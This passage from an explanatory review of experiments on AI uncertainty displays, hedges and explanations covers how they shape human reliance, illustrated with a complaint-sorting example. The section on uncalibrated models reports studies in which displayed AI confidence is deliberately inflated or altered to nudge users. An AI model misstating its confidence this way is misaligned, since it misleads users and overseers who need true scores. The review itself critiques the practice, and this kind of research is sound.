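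Hedges weakened the influence of the AI's wrong answers but did not remove it. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw hedged answers still got far fewer questions right than people without AI, who got 65% of the same questions right. The group without AI also worked faster, averaging 1.6 minutes per question compared with 2.1 for the group that saw unhedged answers.

### How much uncertainty people like

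People may not prefer the wording that helps them judge an answer. Xu, Song and Lee (2025) varied the level of uncertainty in an AI's advice to 156 people playing Codenames, a word-guessing game. Medium uncertainty led to more trust, greater satisfaction and better performance than high or low uncertainty, whether or not the AI was accurate.

If a model always sounded moderately unsure, its wording, like a constant score, would not show users which answers to check. If medium wording does best even when it misdescribes the AI's accuracy, the reason may be that people like a modest adviser, or that they are happy to treat advice as a suggestion in a guessing game. The result doesn't show what would happen if the wording varied with the quality of each suggestion.

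Lower trust does not always mean less use, either. In the Chinese experiment *Dual Effects of Uncertainty Expression in Human-Computer Interaction* (2025), 547 people discussed a controversial scientific topic with a language model. Highly uncertain statements reduced their trust in the information and its source, but made the conversations longer. The researchers interpret the longer conversations as a sign of a stronger wish for information. In a complaints office, the same reaction would take time, which is worthwhile only if the extra questions resolve the doubt.

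### What the words mean to different readers

In these experiments, people distinguished "not sure" from "sure". Finer distinctions are less reliable. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people relied on an answer in a simulated trivia task, depending on the phrase in front of it:

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
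| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" divided readers almost equally, while "quite sure" persuaded nearly all of them, although many English speakers would treat the two as synonyms. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences in the table mean little. The 40-point gap between these two is too large to be explained by the small sample.

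The best-known evidence on probability words comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, assigns an official probability range to terms such as "likely". In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) asked members of the public in 24 countries, using 17 languages, what probabilities the terms conveyed in sentences from IPCC reports. "Very likely" officially means more than 90%, but according to a summary by Fordham University, most people took it to mean about 70%.

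The same difference would matter in the complaint sorter, which has a threshold of 87%. A clerk who reads "very likely" as 70% would check complaints that the company meant to pass unchecked.

For the most extreme terms, where the misunderstanding was worst, printing the official range beside the word doubled the share of readers whose interpretation matched the guidelines. But overall, only 40% of the people who saw the figures gave probabilities within the official ranges, according to a report by Verma, Howgego and Padma for the news site SciDev.Net. Budescu told them that some participants may have mixed in their own opinion of how probable the event was, despite instructions not to.

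This explanation also matters for AI displays, because a clerk who thinks a letter concerns delivery may interpret "very likely billing" as weaker than intended. The printed range cannot prevent that, but it removes one source of disagreement because the clerk no longer has to guess what the company means by the phrase.

In a proposal to the IPCC, Budescu (2016) also recommended letting authors narrow the range when the evidence allows it, for example by writing "likely (65%–75%)". Similarly, a complaint sorter could show "medium (60%–89%)" by default and a narrower range when it has enough labelled cases to support one. People who want a quick impression can then read the word, while those who need to combine the estimate with their own information can use the numbers.

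### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how their GPT and Claude models should behave, and both cover uncertainty. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In versions from 2025, OpenAI adds a rule of thumb that a model should mention uncertainty when doing so would or should change what the user does. OpenAI asks for natural, conversational wording by default and allows percentages where appropriate.

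In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated, to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge where relevant, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has.

OpenAI's ranking has the same structure as the calculation for Kim and colleagues' hedges. A hedge improves a wrong answer and makes a right one worse, so whether to use it depends on the probability that the answer is right and on the size of the two effects. The ranking gives only the order of the outcomes, so it does not determine the threshold for hedging. The rule of thumb goes further by tying the hedge to what the user will do. For a medical question, a small chance of error can justify a warning that would only distract in a trivia game.

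Anthropic's rule forbids using moderately uncertain wording everywhere just because people like it, which Xu and colleagues' result might tempt a developer to do. It also forbids sounding certain to keep users, which is tempting if first-person hedges make people less willing to use a system.

Both companies' approaches depend on the model estimating its own accuracy reliably, and the measurements described earlier show that this reliability varies widely between models and tasks. They also depend on readers understanding the words. Conversational phrases can tell a reader that one answer is much less certain than another. But if the reader must decide whether a case is above or below a threshold such as 87%, "pretty sure" is too vague, and the model should give a number as well.

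## Experiments on adjusting the display or training the user

An exact number is clearer than a phrase, but people can misuse it even when it is calibrated. In the fact-checking experiment, for example, participants saw calibrated probabilities but still gave too much weight to their own research. Researchers have tested both changing the number shown and teaching people to use it better.

### Overstating confidence on purpose

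In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested whether an AI helps people more if it shows more confidence than it has. Participants judged which of two art periods a painting came from, which of two US cities a photo showed, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or which of two income levels a person in a census had. They marked their answer on a sliding scale whose midpoint meant complete uncertainty. They then saw the AI's advice on the same scale and could revise their answer. The "AI" advice was actually the average answer of an earlier group of people. It was roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.074.

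Participants changed their response about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues used these data to build a two-step model of human behaviour. The first step predicts whether someone will react to the advice, and the second predicts how much they will change their response. The researchers then searched for the change to the displayed confidence that the model predicted would lead to the best final answers.

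The change keeps the AI's answer but replaces the logit z of its confidence with αz + β. If α and β are both 1, a confidence of 0.60 becomes 0.80, 0.90 becomes 0.96, and no score is below 0.73. The search produced a large β, so even the AI's least confident advice was shown with fairly high confidence.

Raising the displayed score can help people who overrate their own judgement. Suppose a clerk follows a suggestion only if its score is at least 10 points above the clerk's own confidence. If the clerk is 70% sure of "delivery", the clerk will reject "billing" at 0.75, even if the sorter is usually right in such disagreements. The clerk would accept "billing" if the display showed 0.85. But too large an increase would also persuade the clerk to accept suggestions with a true score of 0.55.

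The researchers then showed new participants either the original scores or the altered ones. In the main experiment, with 50 Americans for each kind of question, the altered scores improved final accuracy on nearly every kind. In a repeat with 50 British participants for paintings and 50 for cities, accuracy with the altered scores was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. The gain was statistically significant when the researchers combined the data from both countries.

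An appendix to *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* describes another test on paintings, with 100 people and four displays. The figures in the last column are adjusted for differences in participants' first answers.

| Display | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Adjusted gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 69.0% | 79.2% | 19.0 |
| Altered scores | 69.9% | 82.7% | 28.5 |
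| Same moderate confidence every time | 63.2% | 79.8% | 26.5 |
| Same very high confidence every time | 70.3% | 81.5% | 29.1 |

Showing very high confidence for every answer worked about as well as showing the fitted curve, although it didn't indicate which answers were doubtful. With only about 25 people per display, small differences mean little. But the result suggests that people gained mainly by following the AI more often, because it was more accurate than they were. The AI was right on 90% of the paintings, compared with 64% for people in the original data. The loan specialists benefited from a plain recommendation for a similar reason.

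Some of the gain may also have come from correcting underconfidence in the advice. The advice was about equally strong for all four kinds of question, on average across right and wrong answers, but it was right on 90% of the paintings and 78% of the census cases. The original scores therefore probably understated its accuracy on paintings, where altering them helped most.

#### The objections

Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their altered scores can mislead users, and say that the method is not yet suitable for practical use. They argue that people are poor at interpreting probabilities, so a changed number may act as a nudge that helps them absorb the information. This works only for readers who make the error that the change is designed to correct. Showing 0.85 misinforms a clerk who would have interpreted the true score of 0.70 correctly. Other people may also read the score, such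 as an auditor or a manager who sets the routing threshold, and they need the true one.

The benefit may also disappear as users gain experience. The model treats people's behaviour as fixed, and participants saw only 32 questions and were not told the right answers. The calculation for the fact-checking task suggested that exaggerated probabilities would do slightly worse than unexaggerated ones once users had learned what the exaggerated figures meant.

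### When a higher score should not mean more trust

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) offer an explanation for why calibrated scores can be hard to use. Most people would trust a suggestion more when its confidence is higher, but the user's own information can make this rule wrong, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated.

Suppose the complaint sorter has only two queues and gives each suggestion a score of 0.60 or 0.80. Before seeing the score, the clerk judges whether the suggestion is plausible or doubtful.

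| Score | Clerk's opinion | Complaints | Suggestion right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Plausible | 400 | 380 (95%) |
| 0.80 | Doubtful | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| 0.60 | Plausible | 250 | 160 (64%) |
| 0.60 | Doubtful | 250 | 140 (56%) |

The sorter is calibrated, since it is right on 400 of the 500 complaints scored 0.80 and 300 of the 500 scored 0.60. The clerk's opinion is useful too, because suggestions the clerk finds plausible are right more often than those the clerk finds doubtful. But a doubtful suggestion is much more likely to be right when its score is 0.60 than when it is 0.80.

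This could easily happen if the clerk can see a photo that isn't part of the sorter's input. At 0.80 the text of the letter is clear, so the clerk doubts the suggestion only when the photo contradicts it, and is usually right. At 0.60 the text is vague, so the clerk doubts many suggestions for no good reason.

The best policy is to reject doubtful suggestions at 0.80 and accept everything else, which gets 760 of the 1,000 complaints right. A clerk who trusts higher scores more would never discover it. This clerk can do no better than reject all doubtful suggestions, which gets 730 right. Accepting every suggestion gets 700 right.

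Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a system's confidence "human-aligned" if a suggestion never becomes less likely to be right when the system's confidence, the user's confidence or both increase. They prove that perfect alignment guarantees that some simple rule is optimal. If alignment is slightly imperfect, the best simple rule is only slightly worse than the optimal one. In the example, alignment fails badly because the chance that a suggestion is right drops from 56% to 20% as the score rises. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) also proves that perfect alignment can help people learn the best policy more efficiently.

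A company can achieve alignment by calibrating the scores separately for each level of the user's confidence. The display would then show 0.95, 0.20, 0.64 and 0.56 for the four rows of the table. For this to work, the clerk must give an opinion first, and the company needs enough labelled complaints for every combination. The clerk's first opinion is useful, but the final decision becomes unnecessary, because a computer that accepted every suggestion with a corrected score above 0.50 would also get 760 complaints right.

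To test the theory, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed answers from 471 people to the same four kinds of question that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. People moved further toward an answer when the AI was more confident in it, as the theory assumes. People with AI advice had a higher AUC than people alone on all four kinds of question, but a higher AUC than the AI alone only on cities, where alignment was best. This is weak evidence because the four tasks differ in other ways, and the researchers advise caution.

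### A card game with more or less alignment

The same researchers, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), then ran an experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. In each of 24 rounds, a computer drew one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile and guessed the colour of the drawn card. They then saw a calibrated AI's probability that it was red, and could change their guess.

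The researchers varied alignment by choosing which 21 cards to show. One group saw misleading samples, with extra black cards when the pile had more red cards than the AI's probability implied, and extra red cards when it had fewer. So at any given AI probability, these participants tended to be less sure of red when red was more likely. A second group saw unbiased samples, and a third saw samples that exaggerated the true difference. Each group had about 100 people.

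The largest misalignment was 20 percentage points with misleading samples, 6 with unbiased ones and 10 with exaggerated ones. When participants did not first guess the pile's more common colour, those with unbiased or exaggerated samples ended up choosing it at least 15 percentage points more often than those with misleading samples.

However, the theory may not explain this gap. Changing the cards also changed what participants knew, and those with misleading samples disagreed with the AI less often, so the AI had fewer chances to correct them. The researchers also calculated that the best simple rule would have done almost equally well in each group, so participants with misleading samples did worse for some reason other than the lack of a good simple rule.

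A fourth group, which saw the same misleading samples, gives a better test of the display. For this group, the AI's probabilities were recalibrated for each level of participants' confidence. This reduced the largest failure of alignment from 20 points to 12, and participants chose the more common colour about 2 points more often. The evidence for this gain is strong when participants' first guess was right but weak when it was wrong. The correction used data from about 260 other players, covering more than 6,000 rounds, which is a lot of data for a gain of 2 points.

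### Correcting for how probabilities feel

Another way to adjust the display draws on prospect theory, a psychological account by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people make risky choices. According to the theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. A common formula for the perceived probability is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where a smaller γ means more distortion. With γ = 0.71, a value that other researchers estimated for Americans, a displayed 90% feels like about 79%, and a displayed 10% feels like about 17%. To convey a true probability of 79%, the display should therefore show about 90%.

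*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested this correction on two tasks. In one, 150 people saw a predicted chance of rain and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people rated how likely they would be to approve a loan, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Everyone judged 20 cases and learned the outcome after each.

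The researchers measured how closely people's ratings followed the predictions. Calibration alone made almost no difference, although it reduced the expected calibration error for rain from 0.089 to 0.008. Ratings followed the predictions most closely when the scores were both calibrated and corrected. The correlation was significantly higher for these scores than for any other version, except that for loans it was not clearly higher than for scores that were only corrected. Participants' stated trust was about the same for all the real predictions.

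A higher correlation does not establish that people made better decisions. It may not even show that they relied on the predictions more, because more extreme numbers can widen the range of ratings and so raise the correlation. Nizri and colleagues tried to rule this out with a version that showed similar numbers but random outcomes. The correlation was lower in that version, but participants could see that the predictions were worthless, so they had a separate reason to ignore them.

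The correction also makes the same adjustment for everyone, as Vodrahalli and colleagues' method does. This is a weakness because a person whose perception is less distorted than the formula assumes would take the displayed 90% too literally.

### Learning to correct the score

People may learn what the confidence numbers mean without any change to the display. Li and Steyvers tested this with 200 people, who each judged 50 answers from an AI. Participants watched an animation of coloured dots for one second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour was more common, along with its confidence score. They decided whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their decision was correct. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.

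The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence related to its accuracy differently in each. In the standard group, answers with confidence above 50% were usually right. The threshold was about 75% for the overconfident AI and about 25% for the underconfident one. In the reversed group, low confidence meant the answer was probably right. The table shows how often participants correctly judged whether the AI was right.

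| AI's confidence | First 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, participants accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end. This supports the objection to deliberate exaggeration, because users who get feedback can learn to discount inflated scores in less than ten minutes.

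In the group with reversed scores, 44% of participants did not learn, meaning they judged no more than 60% of the last 20 answers correctly. In each of the other groups, fewer than 15% did not learn.

#### Baseline trust and sensitivity

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that has two changing quantities. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the chance that the person thinks it is right, then

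log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

The intercept b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers belief in the AI at every level of confidence. The slope w is sensitivity, or how much the person's belief changes with the score. With b = 0 and w = 1, the person's belief matches the score. With w = 0, the person ignores the score, and with a negative w, the person trusts the AI less when its confidence is higher.

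In the overconfident group, b fell from about 0.6 to −1.9, while w rose from about 0.6 to 2.8. At first, participants would have judged an answer shown with 60% confidence about 70% likely to be right, and one shown with 90% confidence about 87% likely. By the end, these estimates were about 32% and 99%. Participants had become more suspicious of the AI in general but also more responsive to its score. A general warning that an AI is overconfident can produce only the first change.

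The model updates both quantities after each answer, in proportion to how surprising the result was. Suppose someone thinks an answer has an 87% chance of being right, and it turns out to be wrong. The surprise is 0.87. This group's learning rate for baseline trust after errors was 0.46, so baseline trust (b) falls by 0.87 × 0.46, or about 0.40. The model matched 75% of participants' decisions.

When the scores were reversed, the people who learned ended with a sensitivity of about −2.2, so they were reading the scale in reverse. Those who did not learn ended at about zero, so they had stopped using the scores. If a sorter were most confident on the cases it most often got wrong, many clerks might come to ignore its confidence.

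#### Why workplaces are harder

Two features of the experiment made learning unusually easy. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. Current models' scores for right and wrong answers overlap much more. Participants also learned the truth immediately after each case.

With more realistic scores, feedback reveals a problem more slowly. If suggestions marked 80% are right only 70% of the time, even a clerk who keeps careful records would need to know the true result for about 140 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In most offices, a clerk finds out about a mistake only if another department returns the complaint, perhaps weeks later, and a wrong rejection may never be discovered.

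The company could train clerks on old complaints whose correct queue is known. But it could instead use the same complaints to recalibrate the scores once for everyone. Clerks who had learned to compensate for the old scores would also have to relearn how to read them after a model update. Training makes more sense when the company cannot change the display.

### A cautious AI as a teacher

People may also learn from an AI to judge their own certainty better. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell in a picture was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells with feedback, then judged 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each judgement, and finally took a test without feedback or AI.

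The AI was 94% accurate in every group. One group saw its original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, more than 80% of which were at most 0.10 or at least 0.90. A third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group with the cautious AI became better calibrated. The expected calibration error of the group's judgements fell by 4.6 percentage points between the first stage and the test. All three groups became about 3 or 4 points more accurate, with no reliable difference between them.

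At the start, participants gave extreme probabilities almost half the time. That much certainty was justified for the recalibrated AI, but not for participants, who were right on only about 70% of the cells. Those who saw the cautious AI adopted its general level of certainty without learning which cells were harder. The test took place in the same session, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would last.

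The best display may therefore depend on its purpose. Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants gave better answers with help from an AI that showed more confidence, whereas these novices learned more from one that showed less. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* recommends that designers keep the true probability available and disclose any altered version used for teaching. Doing both would also answer part of the objection to altering scores for everyday decisions.

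### Knowing one's own accuracy

To decide between their own answer and the AI's, people need to know how reliable their own answer is. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's odds of switching to conflicting AI advice fell by about 42% with each additional point of confidence in their first answer. This is reasonable if their confidence is justified, but their confidence is often unjustified.

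In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 people to estimate the probability that someone in a photo was over 21. About 80% of those working alone were overconfident. AI predictions raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. Among equally able people, those whose self-confidence was one standard deviation better calibrated gained a further 1.4 points. People with low ability who knew it was low gained the most, nearly 10 points.

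The AI predictions were assigned at random but self-knowledge was not, so people who know their own limits may differ in other ways that help them use advice. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tested whether improving self-knowledge changes reliance. They compared three methods: asking people to consider why they might be wrong, having them think of decisions as bets, and giving them feedback on their calibration. Considering why they might be wrong and receiving feedback both brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but people found the former more demanding and liked it less. In a later experiment with AI advice, calibrating self-confidence reduced under-reliance and improved performance but did not reduce over-reliance.

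Just giving people statistics about the AI seems to have less effect. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people judged the ages of the people in 160 photos before and after an AI recommended "over 21" or "under 21". Half were told that the AI was right about 76% of the time and saw, with each recommendation, that it correctly identified 83% of the people over 21 and 70% of those under 21. The two halves revised their estimates similarly, and their final accuracy did not differ significantly. Overall, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, well below the AI's 76.3%.

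The form of the statistics may be partly to blame. A user who sees "over 21" needs to know how often that recommendation is right, which was 73% of the time. "Under 21" was more reliable, at 80%, but the displayed figures of 83% for "over 21" and 70% for "under 21" suggested the opposite. Participants who had seen these figures estimated the accuracy of "over 21" at 71% and that of "under 21" at 62%, which is the wrong order. Those who had not seen them made the same mistake, so the figures did not cause it, but they did not correct it either. A complaints office that wants to inform its clerks should tell them what share of "billing" suggestions are right, rather than what share of billing complaints the sorter finds.

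## Experiments that add explanations

A confidence score tells a clerk how likely a suggestion is to be right, but not what might be wrong with it. Many systems therefore add an explanation. Take the letter about a late parcel, a broken lamp and a missing refund, which the sorter sent to "delivery" with a confidence of 0.48. An explanation could convey several things about it:

| What it conveys | Example | How it could change reliance |
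|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered | Highlighting on "parcel" and "late" | The clerk sees that the sorter gave no weight to the broken lamp |
| Why the answer is right | "The customer mainly complains that the parcel came a week late." | The clerk follows the argument and accepts it, or finds the flaw |
| Why the system is unsure | "The request for a refund points to billing." | The clerk knows what to check |

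All of these explanations can also mislead. Highlighted words may look like evidence when they don't help determine the answer, a fluent argument can support a wrong answer, and a list of doubts can lead a clerk to reject a correct one.

An explanation can seem coherent without describing how the system reached its answer. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the model's computation, plausible if people find it coherent, and useful if it helps them reach their goal. For a clerk, usefulness matters most, since even an unfaithful explanation can point to the sentence that settles the case.

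### Confidence with and without explanations

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations add anything to a confidence score. They recruited 1,626 people on Mechanical Turk for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. They chose the items so that the AI was about as accurate as people, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions.

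Some participants worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer and confidence, and most of them also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted either the words that most influenced the AI or phrases that a researcher had picked as convincing. For logic questions, a researcher wrote an argument of at most two sentences. About 100 people completed each version of each task, and they learned the right answer after every item.

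On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which was better than either people or the AI alone. When they also saw highlighted words, they were right 88% of the time. No explanation did significantly better than showing the answer and confidence alone on any of the tasks.

On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy barely changed.

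Bansal and colleagues hoped to prevent this with an "adaptive" explanation. It gave reasons for only the AI's answer when the AI's confidence was high, and for the two most likely answers when confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often on the low-confidence items, as intended, but their final answers were no more accurate.

An explanation could add little to what the confidence score already showed. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made eight mistakes, and seven of them were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. Someone who took more care with those 25 would therefore be checking nearly every review the AI got wrong.

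Participants still liked the explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the adaptive version with a researcher's highlights said the AI's assistance helped them, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence. If a company let its clerks choose the display, they would probably choose one with explanations, whether or not the explanations reduced errors.

### When persuasion pays

An explanation that makes all advice more convincing can still raise accuracy. Let R be the share of cases in which only the AI is right, and W the share in which only the person is right. If an explanation raises acceptance of the AI's answer by a in the first group and by b in the second, the person's accuracy changes by

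aR − bW.

If the explanation is equally persuasive in both groups, accuracy changes by *a* multiplied by the difference between the AI's accuracy and the person's, as in the rough calculation for the income experiment.

On the beer reviews, the AI was only 2 percentage points more accurate than people, so an explanation that made them accept its answer 10 points more often would have raised their accuracy by 0.2 points, too little for an experiment of this size to detect. The same explanation looks like a success when the AI is far more accurate than its users. Bansal and colleagues looked at eight earlier studies of explanations, and in every one the AI would have done better alone than people did with its help. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with help, while the AI reached 87.0%. An explanation that made those people accept the AI's answer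 10 points more often would have added 3.6 points.

Overall accuracy cannot show whether an explanation helps people judge the AI's advice or only makes them more likely to accept it. To distinguish the two, researchers have to report separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

A narrower accuracy gap between people and the AI also makes a null result likely. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) had 300 people predict either incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. One group saw no AI, another saw its predictions, and a third also saw a simple rule that was enough to produce each prediction. The rules made no significant difference to accuracy on either task. On reoffending, the AI was right about 69% of the time and people alone 64%, so persuading people to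 follow the AI more often could have raised their accuracy only slightly. On that task, ten of the 50 people who saw only predictions did better than the AI, compared with three of the 50 who also saw the rules. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with the rules making people defer more to the AI.

### Making people think, and making checks cheap

There are two main accounts of what would make explanations work better. The first is that people need to think more. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing", which means designing the screen so that people have to think about a case for themselves, for example by giving their own answer before they see the AI's. This reduced over-reliance significantly more than showing explanations alone did.

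The drawback was that people tended to trust and like a design less when it helped them perform better. The benefit also went disproportionately to people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. A company that makes its clerks choose a queue before they see the sorter's suggestion should therefore expect complaints, and the clerks who most need to slow down may benefit least.

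Several of the experiments on displayed confidence included a forcing function, since participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Bansal et al. and Alufaisan et al. showed the AI's answer from the start, as many workplaces do, so their participants could accept it without first thinking the case through.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) give the second account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit, so an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking easy.

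The complaint sorter's costs show how this could work. At a confidence of 0.90, accepting a suggestion unread costs an expected 2 euros. A full review costs 2.60 euros, including 2 euros for the clerk's time, so accepting is better. If the screen shows the deciding sentence and the clerk can reach an equally reliable verdict with 0.50 euros of time, the check costs 1.10 euros in total and becomes worthwhile. Highlighting "parcel" and "late" doesn't have this effect, because the clerk still has to read the whole letter to find out what else it contains.

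Checking is less worthwhile for the clerk than for the company, because the clerk makes the effort while the company bears most of the consequences of mistakes. A busy clerk will therefore check only if it takes very little effort.

The first account leads to designs that force people to check the AI's answer, and the second to designs that make checking easier. Under both accounts, an explanation that people only read and can't test against anything is unlikely to help.

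### More confident but no more accurate

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports an experiment that separates the effect of an explanation from the effect of the AI's answer. 27 master's students solved up to 16 visual puzzles, each asking for the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either an explanation written by a language model or a heatmap showing which parts of the picture had influenced the AI. At each stage they could change their answer and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

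| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made participants more accurate but no more confident. The explanation raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 33.7% of the time both before and after they read the explanation.

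The rise in confidence is small, and the explanation may not have caused it. No group looked at the puzzle a third time without an explanation, and people may feel surer each time they reconsider an answer. With only 27 people, the study also can't rule out a gain in accuracy.

A second experiment with 100 students compared separate groups on ten of these puzzles, six of which the AI got right. Students working alone solved 24.6%, and the four groups with AI help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. Students who read a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those who saw its probabilities. That difference just missed statistical significance, and the two groups saw answers from different AI models, so some mistakes may have been easier to spot than others.

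### Explaining the system's doubt

If arguments for an answer persuade people too well, explaining the system's doubts might correct the balance. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that is also a chapter of the thesis, tested this with 208 people. Each person saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a language model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. For each claim, they chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

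One group saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw reasons for the level of certainty, such as two passages that contradicted each other. A third saw only a sentence giving the verdict and the percentage. Everyone could open the two documents the model had based its verdict on. The table gives the share of verdicts that people used.

| | Reasons for the certainty | Reasons for the verdict | No reasons |
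|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Verdict wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Certainty above 50% | 57.9% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
| Certainty below 50% | 45.7% | 50.0% | 43.8% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdicts, nor did it help them tell right verdicts from wrong ones. The gap between the first two rows is 39 points with reasons for the certainty, 37 with reasons for the verdict and 37 with no reasons.

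The experiment was a hard test for explanations of uncertainty because the model's certainty was unrelated to its accuracy. Warren and colleagues chose the claims so that the model was right on half of those with high certainty and half of those with low certainty. Participants still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. Explanations of uncertainty might be more useful when a system is less certain about the cases it is more likely to get wrong. Some participants found the explanations contradictory and confusing because they listed reasons for and against the same verdict.

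Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than the explanations or any other source of information. In the group without reasons, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Some people evidently read the explanation instead of the documents. That saved work and did no measurable harm here, but it would be risky if the model's account of its sources were wrong.

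The documents opened on the same screen with one click. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies, where people had to follow links to other sites, only 10% to 28% did so. This is consistent with the account that people check when checking takes little effort.

### Good explanations and convincing ones

To be helpful, an explanation should be convincing because of the same features that make it reliable. *AI, Take the Wheel* examined this in a quiz contest with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems of different designs. In one part of the contest, each team gave its own answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

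They measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI's answer was right and whether people chose it. A language model's rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question predicted correctness with 76% accuracy, and its rating of how coherent the reasoning was, with 72%. More superficial features predicted people's choices, including the presence of quotations (70% accuracy) and similarity in meaning to the question (66%). Only one feature, whether the explanation tied its answer to evidence in the question, was among the six best predictors of both.

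Explanations that cited particular clues were also associated with a 12% higher rate of abandoning wrong answers. But the explanations were not randomly assigned, and the questions may have been easier when the AI could cite the right clue.

Stated confidence did worse. When the teams revised their answers, an observer attributed only 2.2% of the decisions to confidence scores and 4.4% to explanations. Most rested on agreement between the AI systems or on the players' own knowledge. The decisions based on confidence were right 52.3% of the time. The two AI systems came from different developers and their confidence scores were not on the same scale, so an answer that one scored at 93% could be less likely to be right than an answer the other scored at 87%. An explanation that cites a clue doesn't have this problem, because the players can check it against the question.

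### Averages over many experiments

Single experiments may be too small to reveal a modest benefit, which is a reason to pool them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The table splits these averages by what the experiments showed participants.

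| Display | Results | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 142 | +0.62 | −0.25 |
| No explanation | 228 | +0.65 | −0.21 |
| Confidence | 101 | +0.59 | −0.12 |
| No confidence | 269 | +0.66 | −0.29 |

None of the differences between showing and not showing explanations or confidence is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to focus less on these features and instead study how to divide work between people and AI.

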